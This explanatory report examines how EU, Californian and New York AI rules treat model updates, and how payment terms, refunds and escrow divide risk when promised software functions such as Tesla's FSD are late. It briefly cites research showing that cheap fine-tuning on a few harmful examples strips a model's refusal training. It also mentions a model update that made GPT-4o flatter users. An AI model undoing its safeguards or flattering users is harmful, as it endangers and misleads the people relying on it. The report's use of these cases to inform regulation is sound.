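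Under the EU AI Act, a substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a change after release as substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modifies the purpose for which the provider assessed it. If another company makes the modification, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. Whether a change is substantial can also matter after an accident, because the Product Liability Directive uses the thresholds for substantial modification in safety laws such as the AI Act.

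Article 43(4) adds an exemption for systems that keep learning after release. According to *Article 43*, a page of the European Commission's guide to the Act, a change in such a system isn't substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and recorded it in the technical documentation. A model that the provider freezes and retrains every year doesn't keep learning in this sense. Planned changes to that model can still avoid counting as substantial, because the general definition covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan.

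This resembles the FDA's approach but is much looser. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how much detail the advance description needs. A provider could list every data source, test and minimum accuracy level, or write only that it will retrain the model each year to keep it accurate. The FDA can reject the vaguer description. In the EU, providers of most high-risk systems outside regulated products carry out the assessment themselves, so no outsider would normally read the description before release. The main exception is biometrics, where some providers must involve an independent body.

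The Act is also unclear about how much a change must affect compliance. The definition requires that compliance "is affected", while Recital 128 refers to any change that "may affect" it. Almost any retraining may affect accuracy, so under the recital's wording providers would need a new assessment for nearly every update they hadn't planned. If a change counted only when it made the system fall short of a requirement, the rule would cover very few updates, since a provider that knew of the failure couldn't lawfully release the update anyway.

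CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, applies the definition of a substantial change to software that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the employer starts using the software to choose existing staff for promotion and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates, the change is probably substantial. The answer is less clear if the employer uses it for all vacancies, retrains it on the latest year of applications, or lowers the score needed for the shortlist. Lowering the score involves no new code or data but could still exclude more people from one group than another.

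The European Commission is preparing guidelines on these questions. CERRE wants them to leave routine updates outside the rule, which would suit its members. But it also suggests that the Commission consider checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial one.

### Systems sold before the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and education, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

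Article 111 exempts systems already on the market by the relevant date from these duties, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The amendment's recitals apply this exemption to a whole model line, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of a recruitment system in November 2027 can keep selling identical copies in 2030 without a conformity assessment. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

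This rule gives companies a reason to stop improving their products, though it would be unreasonable to make them reassess every old system at once. A provider that redesigns an old model to make it fairer may have to put the whole system through an assessment, while one that leaves the model alone has no new duties, even if the model becomes less accurate as the job market changes. A company can also avoid the assessment by making its last big change just before the deadline.

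Article 111 refers to "significant changes" rather than "substantial modifications". A recital in the original Act treats the two terms as equivalent in substance, but this doesn't work well for older systems. A change is a substantial modification only if the provider hadn't planned for it in the first conformity assessment, and many older systems will never have had that assessment. So it is unclear whether a provider can rely on a plan it wrote before the duties began.

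### What the EU expects of the largest models

A general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude has no single intended purpose to assess, so the AI Act regulates it separately. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has this risk. Companies can use a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show how they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

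Under that chapter, a company gives the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. It must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. The Code's examples include further training, access to new tools, more computing power per answer, a serious incident, and better tests that cast doubt on the old ones. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new risk assessment before releasing the change.

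For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed or another exception applies. This partly addresses the problem of many small changes, because the company must consider their combined effect even if no single change justified a new report.

The Code remains voluntary. According to the amendment's recitals, it has limited legal effect and doesn't create a presumption that a company complies with the Act. A company that hasn't signed still has to assess and reduce systemic risks, but can propose its own way of doing so. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

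A company that modifies another's model can become the provider of the modified version. CERRE notes that this depends on whether the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use computing power as an indicator, with a threshold of one third of the amount used to train the original model. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, another company would need to use more than 10²⁵ to modify it. A company that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

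Hardly any business that adapts a model to its own documents will come near that threshold. The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies from duties they couldn't meet, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues showed that further training on as few as ten harmful examples could undo much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's training to refuse dangerous requests, for less than $0.20. A modifier could do the same to a much more capable model and remain far below the threshold.

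### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later training by the same developer. A developer must publish a report on its website by the day it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must include the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, such as the model helping someone cause more than 50 deaths.

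SB 53 leaves "substantially modified" undefined and requires large developers to publish how they decide when a modification is big enough to need a report. Each company can use a test that fits its models, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that ignores its own test. But a company can also choose a test that few updates will meet, and two companies could lawfully treat the same kind of update differently.

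New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and later amended to resemble California's law, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. It appears to require public reports in the same circumstances as California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California usually allows 15 days. It therefore tightens the reporting of failures more than the reporting of updates.

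### Three updates

Suppose an AI company makes three changes to a model that meets the EU and Californian size thresholds. It rewrites the system prompt, trains the model further to sound warmer, and lets it fill in forms and press buttons on websites. Another company's recruitment software in the EU uses the same model. The table shows how the rules would likely treat these changes once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply.

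| Update | New assessment of the recruitment software? | Updated report under the EU Code? | New public report in California? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed system instruction | Only if it alters how the software treats applicants | Usually not, unless it removes a safeguard | Probably not |
| Training that alters tone | Unclear until someone tests the rankings | Unclear | Depends on the company's own test |
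| Ability to act on websites | Probably, if the software uses it and the provider hadn't planned for it | Very probably, before release | Probably, but the company decides |

Changing the recruitment software's instructions to require British spelling has no important effect, but telling it to prefer applicants without gaps in their employment could put many mothers at a disadvantage, and so affect compliance with the Act's requirements on bias. CERRE's list of changes that could matter includes revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. For the model itself, an edit matters under the Code if the company's case for safety relied on the deleted words. The edit that made Grok talk about "white genocide" was a glaring failure, but it probably wouldn't have required a new report under any of these rules.

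Training for tone is the hardest case. Further training can also change unrelated answers, so the recruitment company can't assume that its rankings have stayed the same. The Code covers changes in a model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave, and lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies must assess. A model that flatters people, as GPT-4o did in April 2025, has arguably moved toward harmful manipulation. But the update would count only if it materially undermined the safety case made by the company updating the model, and a company that expects a subtle effect will probably decide that it doesn't.

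If the AI company makes this change behind the same model name, the recruitment company may not know about it. The Act doesn't settle whether a change to a supplier's model alone counts as a substantial modification of the software that uses it, or who has to notice the change. CERRE raises a similar problem with vendors that replace the underlying model in an upgrade. The recruitment company would be wise to pin a snapshot of the model and retest before switching to another.

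Letting the model act on websites fits the rules best, because the Code specifically mentions access to additional tools. But the new ability could come entirely from the software around the model, leaving its weights unchanged. A Californian developer could then argue that it has released a new product but not a modified model. CERRE identifies a further gap for general-purpose assistants. An assistant with access to a company's systems might start sorting job applications as part of a larger task, although nobody decided to use it for recruitment. The Act assumes that someone chooses a system's purpose, so it is unclear who would then be the provider of a high-risk system.

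### Advance plans or fresh review

Advance plans work best for changes that a company can predict and measure. In the scanner example, the update's purpose is clear, and later tests can show which patients had cancer. If the old version finds 85% of cancers on the new scanners and the retrained one finds 94%, and those scanners examine 200 people with lung cancer a month, the update finds 18 more cancers each month. A five-month review would delay about 90 detections, though radiologists would catch some of them without the software. The review would mostly repeat a test that the FDA had already agreed to.

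Strict review also discourages companies from improving their devices. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, report that European manufacturers often sell devices with a static AI model because updates can require a costly new assessment. (Cobbaert works for Philips, which makes such devices.) The reform, still under negotiation in August 2026, would bring plans like the FDA's into EU medical-device law. But Freyer and colleagues point out that a plan covers only changes the manufacturer can predict when it applies, and that makers of the most innovative devices often can't predict them.

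An authorised plan can also fail to cover harm that a change causes outside the device. CERRE describes a hospital where one system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to set the sensitivity of alarms on the ward. The first system's maker recalibrates it under an authorised plan, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But the second system's maker tested it with the old scores, so the alarms may now respond too late for some people. Neither company has broken its plan, and a new review of the first system alone would probably miss the problem too. Someone has to test the two systems together, and only the hospital has both.

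As with new driving functions, a new review makes more sense when a change adds an ability or a new group of patients, because nobody can set a sensible pass mark before knowing what could go wrong. But a new review helps only if the reviewer is independent and competent. Under the AI Act, the provider of recruitment software usually carries out any new conformity assessment itself, so a detailed plan that an official has read and approved could protect people better.

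General-purpose chatbots fit neither method well. Their makers can't list every use in advance, and an outside review of each update would take longer than the few weeks that often separate updates. A company could still commit in advance to a fixed set of tests, including one for sycophancy, and to halting a release if the results cross a set limit. None of these rules requires it to publish such limits for ordinary changes in behaviour. The EU Code's updated reports go to the AI Office, not to the model's users, so customers may learn nothing about changes to their chatbot.

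## How payment terms divide the risk

None of these regulators can make a company deliver a function it has promised, and lawsuits over missing functions take years. In the meantime, payment terms determine who is short of money, because a customer who has paid in full has to win a refund, while one who hasn't paid yet can keep the money.

### Why sellers release early

*Sell First, Fix Later* (2006), by Ashish Arora, Jonathan Caulkins and Rahul Telang, uses an economic model to explain why a company may sell software it knows is faulty. Writing a fix costs the same for a thousand customers as for a million, because copying it costs almost nothing. A company with more customers can therefore afford to spend more on fixes after the sale, and needs to finish less beforehand.

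In simplified notation, which is not the paper's own, the seller's profit is:

Profit = n × [p(t) − (1 − q) × h × B(t)] − K(q)

- n is the number of customers.
- t is the release date, and p(t) is what each customer would pay for a faultless product released then. It falls as the seller waits.
- B(t) is the number of faults left at release. It falls with more testing.
- q is the share of those faults that the seller repairs afterwards.
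- h is how much less a customer will pay for each fault that stays unrepaired.
- K(q) is the cost of the repairs, which does not depend on n.

Suppose a program has 100 faults, and each unrepaired fault lowers its value to a customer by $1. Another month of testing would remove 20 faults, but the delay would lower the price by $10. The company could also spend $3 million after the sale to repair 75% of the remaining faults. The table adds up these costs per customer.

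| Choice | 20,000 customers | 1 million customers |
|---|---|---|
| Release now, no repairs | $100 | $100 |
| Test for a month, no repairs | $90 | $90 |
| Release now, repair later | $175 | $28 |
| Test for a month, repair later | $180 | $33 |

The small company should test for another month, and the large one should release immediately and repair later. If each repair instead needed a $150 workshop visit, the large company would face the small company's costs and would also do better to wait. (The example leaves out testers' wages. A large company can spread those over more customers too, which pulls somewhat the other way.)

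Early release is not necessarily bad for customers. Arora and his co-authors conclude that a software monopolist releases later, and with fewer bugs, than is best for society, presumably because it can't charge customers for the full benefit of having the product sooner. Arora and colleagues' 2003 working paper adds a competitor to the model. There, the company with the more valuable product releases even earlier and with more bugs, but also spends more on repairs.

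Later models add other reasons to release early. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, include customers who help the company find faults by sending crash reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million a day. In their model, early release also harms the company's reputation among users who suffer from the faults, and in some cases more customer reporting makes it better to wait. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, find that paying outside hackers to report security holes can also favour earlier release, though in practice the company must be able to check the reports and send out repairs safely.

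In the model, early release can be good for customers because they know roughly how faulty the product is and pay less for it. But a customer who believes an advertisement for a future function pays as if the function will work. The seller then collects the higher price upfront and bears the cost of failure only if customers later sue, demand refunds or buy from someone else.

The model also fails when a promised function needs more than the hardware can deliver. Spending more on software cannot then raise q to the promised level, and the only repair is a retrofit, which costs roughly the same for every unit. The seller therefore cannot spread the cost by selling more cars. If the seller isn't sure the hardware is good enough, each additional car it sells on the promise adds to what it may have to pay.

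### What a promise is worth to the buyer

A customer who pays for a future function is buying a chance of getting it. Take a buyer who pays $8,000 for a function that would be worth $99 a month, in a car the buyer keeps for 12 years. These are close to real prices, since LoSavio paid Tesla $8,000 in 2017 and Tesla has charged $99 a month for FSD. If the function arrives after d years with probability P, the buyer breaks even when:

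P × $99 × 12 × (12 − d) = $8,000

If the function arrives after four years, the buyer can use it for 96 months, worth $9,504. The buyer breaks even only if the chance of its arriving is at least $8,000 ÷ $9,504, or about 84%. After eight years only 48 months remain, worth $4,752, so the buyer loses money even if the function is certain to arrive. To break even, the buyer needs the function to arrive within about five years and three months of the purchase.

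The seller gives the buyer only a small discount for taking this risk. Someone who waited four years and then subscribed would pay $9,504 over the rest of the car's life, or nothing if the function never came. A buyer who pays in advance saves at most $1,504 and could lose $8,000.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which means counting later benefits for less because money in hand can earn interest. At 5% a year, eight years of the function starting in year five are worth about $6,500 on the day of purchase, so the buyer should refuse to pay $8,000 even if the function is certain to arrive after four years.

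But the calculation gives no value to functions that already work. FSD has steered and braked under supervision for years, and many owners like it. If the buyer values that at $40 a month from the first day, it is worth $5,760 over 12 years. Ignoring interest, the purchase then breaks even if the finished function has only about a 40% chance of arriving after four years, or 79% after eight.

The finished function may also be worth much more than $99 a month. Tesla charges private Cybercab buyers $299 a month for self-driving software. If the function is worth that much, the buyer breaks even with a 28% chance of delivery after four years. An early buyer also avoids later price rises, and FSD's price rose considerably. So paying in advance could be reasonable for someone who thought unsupervised driving was likely within a few years. But the buyer had to estimate that likelihood from what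 the seller said, and Tesla was telling buyers that the hardware was already sufficient.

### Money received but not yet earned

When a company takes payment for something it hasn't yet supplied, accounting rules require it to record the money as deferred revenue, a liability it reduces as it supplies what it owes. If a customer pays $1,200 for a year of service, the company counts $100 as revenue each month.

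Tesla's *Revenue Recognition*, a note in its annual report for 2025, gives one combined figure for FSD, internet access, free charging and over-the-air updates:

| | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Deferred revenue at the start of 2025 | 3,599 |
| Deferred revenue at the end of 2025 | 3,867 |
| Counted as revenue during 2025 | 956 |
| Expected to become revenue during 2026 | 904 |

Tesla expected to earn less than a quarter of the $3.87 billion within a year. That total also includes free charging and internet access, which last for years too, so it does not show how much customers have paid for unsupervised driving.

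It also reflects Tesla's view of what it owes. In the third quarter of 2024, Tesla counted $326 million of FSD money as earned after releasing FSD for its Cybertruck and the new version of Smart Summon. This may be correct accounting, because Tesla did supply those functions, but the liability can shrink while customers are still waiting for the function they most wanted. Tesla's accounts now call the product "FSD (Supervised)", and if the company thinks it owes only supervised driving, it can treat the promise as kept.

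A company can spend the cash it records as deferred revenue on factories or wages as soon as it arrives, so the money isn't set aside for customers. Tesla can afford to pay its customers back, because it had about $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026). A start-up with deferred revenue may not have enough cash to do the same.

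Tesla gives some of its business customers much better terms than it gives car buyers. Tesla (2025) explains that large buyers of its battery storage systems pay in stages as a project progresses. Some of their contracts guarantee a minimum performance, and Tesla may have to pay a sum agreed in advance if the system falls short. Car buyers have to accept the terms on the order page if they want the car, but a power company can negotiate because it spends a great deal and has its own lawyers and engineers.

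### Who loses under each arrangement

| Arrangement | Who has the money before the function works? | Who loses if it never works? | What if the seller goes bankrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | Seller | Customer, unless a court or arbitrator orders a refund | Customer may lose nearly everything |
| Subscription that starts on delivery | Customer | Seller, which gets no income from it | Customer loses the service and perhaps a month's fee |
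| Advance payment with a right to a refund | Seller | Mostly the seller | Customer may lose nearly everything |
| Free retrofit | Seller | Seller pays for new parts, and the customer bears the delay | Customer gets no new parts |
| Part of the price withheld | Customer has the withheld part | Both | Customer keeps the withheld part |
| Money in escrow | An independent holder | Seller | Customer gets the money back |

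A subscription moves much of the risk to the seller, because a disappointed customer can stop paying. *Patching the Cloud*, a study of release timing, notes that a vendor also bears more of the cost of defects when it runs the software itself than when customers run it on their own machines.

Tesla has moved in this direction. On its earnings call for the last quarter of 2025, it said it had about 1.1 million paid FSD users, 70% of whom had bought the package outright, and it was switching to subscriptions only. By the third quarter of 2026, 苏 reports, Tesla reported 1.74 million active subscriptions, up 67% from a year earlier, and more than three-quarters of its new cars in North America came with one. The 1.74 million probably includes outright buyers, because a 67% rise implies about 1.04 million a year earlier, when only about a third of a million customers can have been paying monthly.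 If around 770,000 outright buyers remain, nearly a million people now subscribe.

Subscribers still bear some risk. Someone who chose a Tesla because it might one day drive itself can cancel the software subscription but will still have the car. Subscribers also pay more if the software succeeds, since Musk has said that the monthly price will rise as FSD improves, but that is a fair exchange for not having to pay if it fails.

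A right to a refund works best with a fixed date, because without one the seller can always say that the function is still coming. Even a full refund does not fully compensate the customer, because $8,000 invested at 5% would have earned about $1,700 in four years. A seller that had to add interest would have less reason to keep customers waiting. Whether customers get their money back also depends on the seller's finances and the refund's terms. When Humane shut down its service, it repaid only the most recent buyers.

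### Volvo's replacement computer

If the hardware is the problem, the customer may prefer a retrofit to a refund, because a retrofit could still deliver the function. Volvo Cars' *Upgrading your EX90 with a new core computer* offers a free one to owners of EX90s from the 2025 model year. The new computer has two Nvidia Drive AGX Orin processors. Volvo told owners it would bring better performance, lower battery consumption, new features and others that had "previously been delayed".

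According to InsideEVs, the new computer can perform more than 500 trillion operations a second, and Volvo wanted that power partly for its plans for automated driving. The first EX90s had so many software problems that Volvo had to move staff from developing new functions to fixing existing ones. The retrofit was therefore partly an investment for Volvo, because supporting one type of computer is cheaper than writing and testing every update for two.

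Volvo pays for the parts and labor, but The Drive's *Volvo and Polestar Are Retrofitting EVs With New Supercomputer Chips for Free* explains that owners have to take the car to a dealer, which takes time. Owners who skip the visit stop receiving software improvements, because Volvo's latest software doesn't run on the old computer.

Volvo kept its costs manageable by acting in early 2025, only months after the first deliveries, and by having designed the car so that dealers could replace the computer. Tesla's proposals to retrofit HW3 cars came years later and concerned millions of cars. A carmaker that is unsure of its hardware can make a later retrofit much cheaper by putting the computer where a technician can reach it and leaving spare capacity in the wiring. This adds a small cost to every car, including those that never need a new computer, but it gives the customer more assurance than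 a forecast that the original hardware will be enough.

### The F-35 jets delivered without finished software

The US military used a stronger remedy with the F-35, a fighter jet made by Lockheed Martin. In 2023 new jets began coming off the production line with Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a set of more powerful computers and displays whose software was not ready. The Pentagon refused to accept jets with TR-3 for a year, until July 2024, so Lockheed parked them.

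The Pentagon then agreed to take the jets with a version of the TR-3 package that Defense One (2025) calls "truncated". The jets could be used for training but not for combat. According to press reports at the time, the Pentagon withheld about $7 million per jet while it was refusing the jets, and about $5 million per jet afterwards until the software was fit for combat. At the later rate, the total for a hundred jets is about $500 million.

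The $5 million that the Pentagon withheld on each F-35 was a small share of the price. The cheapest version costs a little over $80 million, so the Pentagon was still paying about 94% of the price for a jet it could not send into combat. If Lockheed eventually finishes the work, withholding only delays payment. At 5% interest, a year's delay costs Lockheed about $250,000 per jet, or 0.3% of the price. The risk of never receiving the $5 million matters more, but only if Lockheed believes the Pentagon might keep it.

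The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found that other payments weakened the effect of withholding money. Lockheed delivered 110 jets in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, according to AVweb's *F-35 Continues to Face Major Delays*. The programme office paid the company hundreds of millions of dollars in performance fees while the delays grew, The Edge Singapore reports. GAO recommended changing fees that unintentionally rewarded late delivery.

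The Pentagon was also paying for much of the delay itself. It awarded the TR-3 work in 2018 at an expected cost of $712 million, and by GAO's 2025 report it was absorbing $1.14 billion in extra costs. Covering the contractor's overruns offset much of the pressure created by withholding $5 million per jet.

Better programming by Lockheed would not fix every cause of the delay. According to Defense One, GAO blamed unstable software, a main processor that had quality problems and was delivered late, and a late set of sensors. Programme officials said in 2025 that the processor was no longer causing delays but that the sensors would not be finished until 2026.

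Lockheed delivered a record 191 jets in 2025, including many it had parked during the refusal. But in February 2026, US media reported that some new American jets were still arriving incomplete, without a radar, because a new radar model was also late.

GAO reported in June 2026 that only one in four F-35s could perform all its missions, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). That figure covers the whole fleet, including older jets waiting for spare parts, so it does not measure the TR-3 problem. The same report found that the programme office had calculated incentive fees with a formula that differed from the one in the contract, and had given auditors three different versions of its records. By March 2026 the Defense Department had carried out 14 of the 46 recommendations GAO had made since 2014 on operating and maintaining the F-35.

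The Pentagon has more bargaining power than any car buyer and expects to buy 2,470 of these jets (GAO, 2025). It still could not get finished software by withholding money, partly because it needed the jets and could not buy them from anyone else. Withholding did give it some protection against paying in full for an incomplete product. For withholding to do more, the withheld share would have to be closer to the value of the missing function, and the buyer would have to stop paying bonuses until the function worked.

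### What Fisker's customers lost

Fisker, a Californian electric-car start-up, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024, about a year after it began delivering its Ocean SUV in the United States. It had sold the car with some functions to be added later, including adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car in front. Owners were relying on Fisker to supply that software, fix the many faults in the existing software, and run the servers behind the car's app.

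Fisker owners lost most of their cars' resale value, their warranty and any realistic prospect of getting the missing functions from the company. In March 2024 Fisker had already cut the price of the most expensive version from $61,499 to $37,499, which lowered the value of cars that customers had just bought. During the bankruptcy it told owners they would have to pay for the labour in recall repairs, but backed down after the government objected.

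Some software support survived because a business needed it. American Lease, which rents cars to ride-hailing drivers in New York, agreed to buy more than 3,000 unsold Fisker Oceans for up to $46.25 million, or about $14,000 each. It then learned that Fisker could not simply move the cars' connections to a new server. The purchase nearly collapsed before American Lease agreed to pay another $2.5 million for five years of technical support, including access to the software.

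The $2.5 million comes to less than $800 per car, or about $160 a year. Spread over the roughly 11,000 Oceans Fisker built, it would be about $45 per car a year. Keeping existing software running seems affordable compared with the price of a car, though this sum would not have paid for much new development. Private owners could not have made this deal individually. Thousands of them formed an association, which looked for spare parts, hired technical help and worked with American Lease to keep the cars connected.

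Bankruptcy law gives limited protection to customers who have paid in advance. In the United States, people who paid for goods or services they never received can claim up to $3,800 each ahead of ordinary creditors. The limit was $3,350 when Fisker failed. Lenders with a claim on the company's property are still paid first. If a customer paid $8,000 for software that never arrived, and ordinary creditors get five cents on the dollar, the customer would recover about $4,000 at best. The amount would be much lower if the lenders take nearly everything or the court decides that the company had already supplied part of the software.

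A customer who pays by credit card can claim from the card company instead of the seller. In Britain, the card company shares the seller's liability for purchases costing more than £100 and up to £30,000. This protection is useful for a $699 gadget, but few people buy a car this way, and a claim may be hard to prove when a function is merely late.

### Putting the code in escrow

Businesses that depend on a small supplier's software often require an escrow agreement, under which the supplier deposits its source code, the version that programmers can read and change, with an independent company. If the supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product, that company releases the code to the customer, who can hire someone else to maintain it. US bankruptcy law generally lets a customer with a licence keep these rights, but does not make the bankrupt supplier write more updates.

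For a connected car, the source code alone would not be enough. Someone taking over the Ocean's software would need:

- the tools and instructions for turning the code into a working update
- the cryptographic keys that the car checks before it installs anything
- the server software and customer records behind the app
- permission to use code, maps and other material that belongs to suppliers

The maker would have to renew the deposit with every release, and the escrow company would have to test that it could build a working update from each deposit. The keys also create a risk, because a thief who obtained them could send harmful software to every car. Splitting them among several holders reduces that risk but slows urgent repairs.

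Code escrow can keep a product running, and Fisker's customers would have been better off with it. An owners' association or a fleet owner could have taken over the software without first negotiating with a company in liquidation. But escrow cannot deliver a function that nobody has finished writing or that the hardware cannot support. For an AI model, the deposit would have to include the weights, and customers would need to pay for servers to run them.

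### Putting the money in escrow

Escrow of funds deals more directly with a broken promise. The buyer's $8,000 goes to an independent holder, who pays the seller if the function works by a set date and otherwise returns the money to the buyer. The seller can't spend the money in the meantime, so the buyer is protected even if the seller goes bankrupt. The seller also has a strong reason to be realistic about the date.

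The main drawback is that the seller has to finance development some other way. If it borrows $8,000 at 5% for four years, it pays about $1,700 in interest, less whatever the escrow account earns, and will probably pass some of this on to customers. A large carmaker could afford that. A start-up might be unable to build the product without its customers' money, which is a loss if the product would have been good. But customers who fund a start-up this way are financing a risky business without receiving any shares in it.

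A cheaper method is to let the seller use the money but require an insurer or bank to guarantee refunds. The EU already requires package holiday companies to protect customers' payments against insolvency in this way. An insurer would charge more to cover a promise it considered doubtful, so the premium would give buyers an independent estimate of how likely the seller is to deliver. For a function as uncertain as unsupervised driving, insurers might cover only the seller's bankruptcy.

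Both methods need a clear test of delivery. "Full self-driving" is too vague, because the seller could release a system that works on a few motorways and claim the money. An agreement might instead release $2,000 when the car can park itself, $3,000 when it can drive without supervision on motorways in the buyer's country, and the last $3,000 when it can do so on ordinary roads. A buyer who got only the first function within five years would recover $6,000. The parties would also have to decide what happens if the software is ready but a regulator has not approved it. The simplest answer is to return the money on the agreed date, since the buyer can't use the function without approval and can still pay for it later if it arrives.
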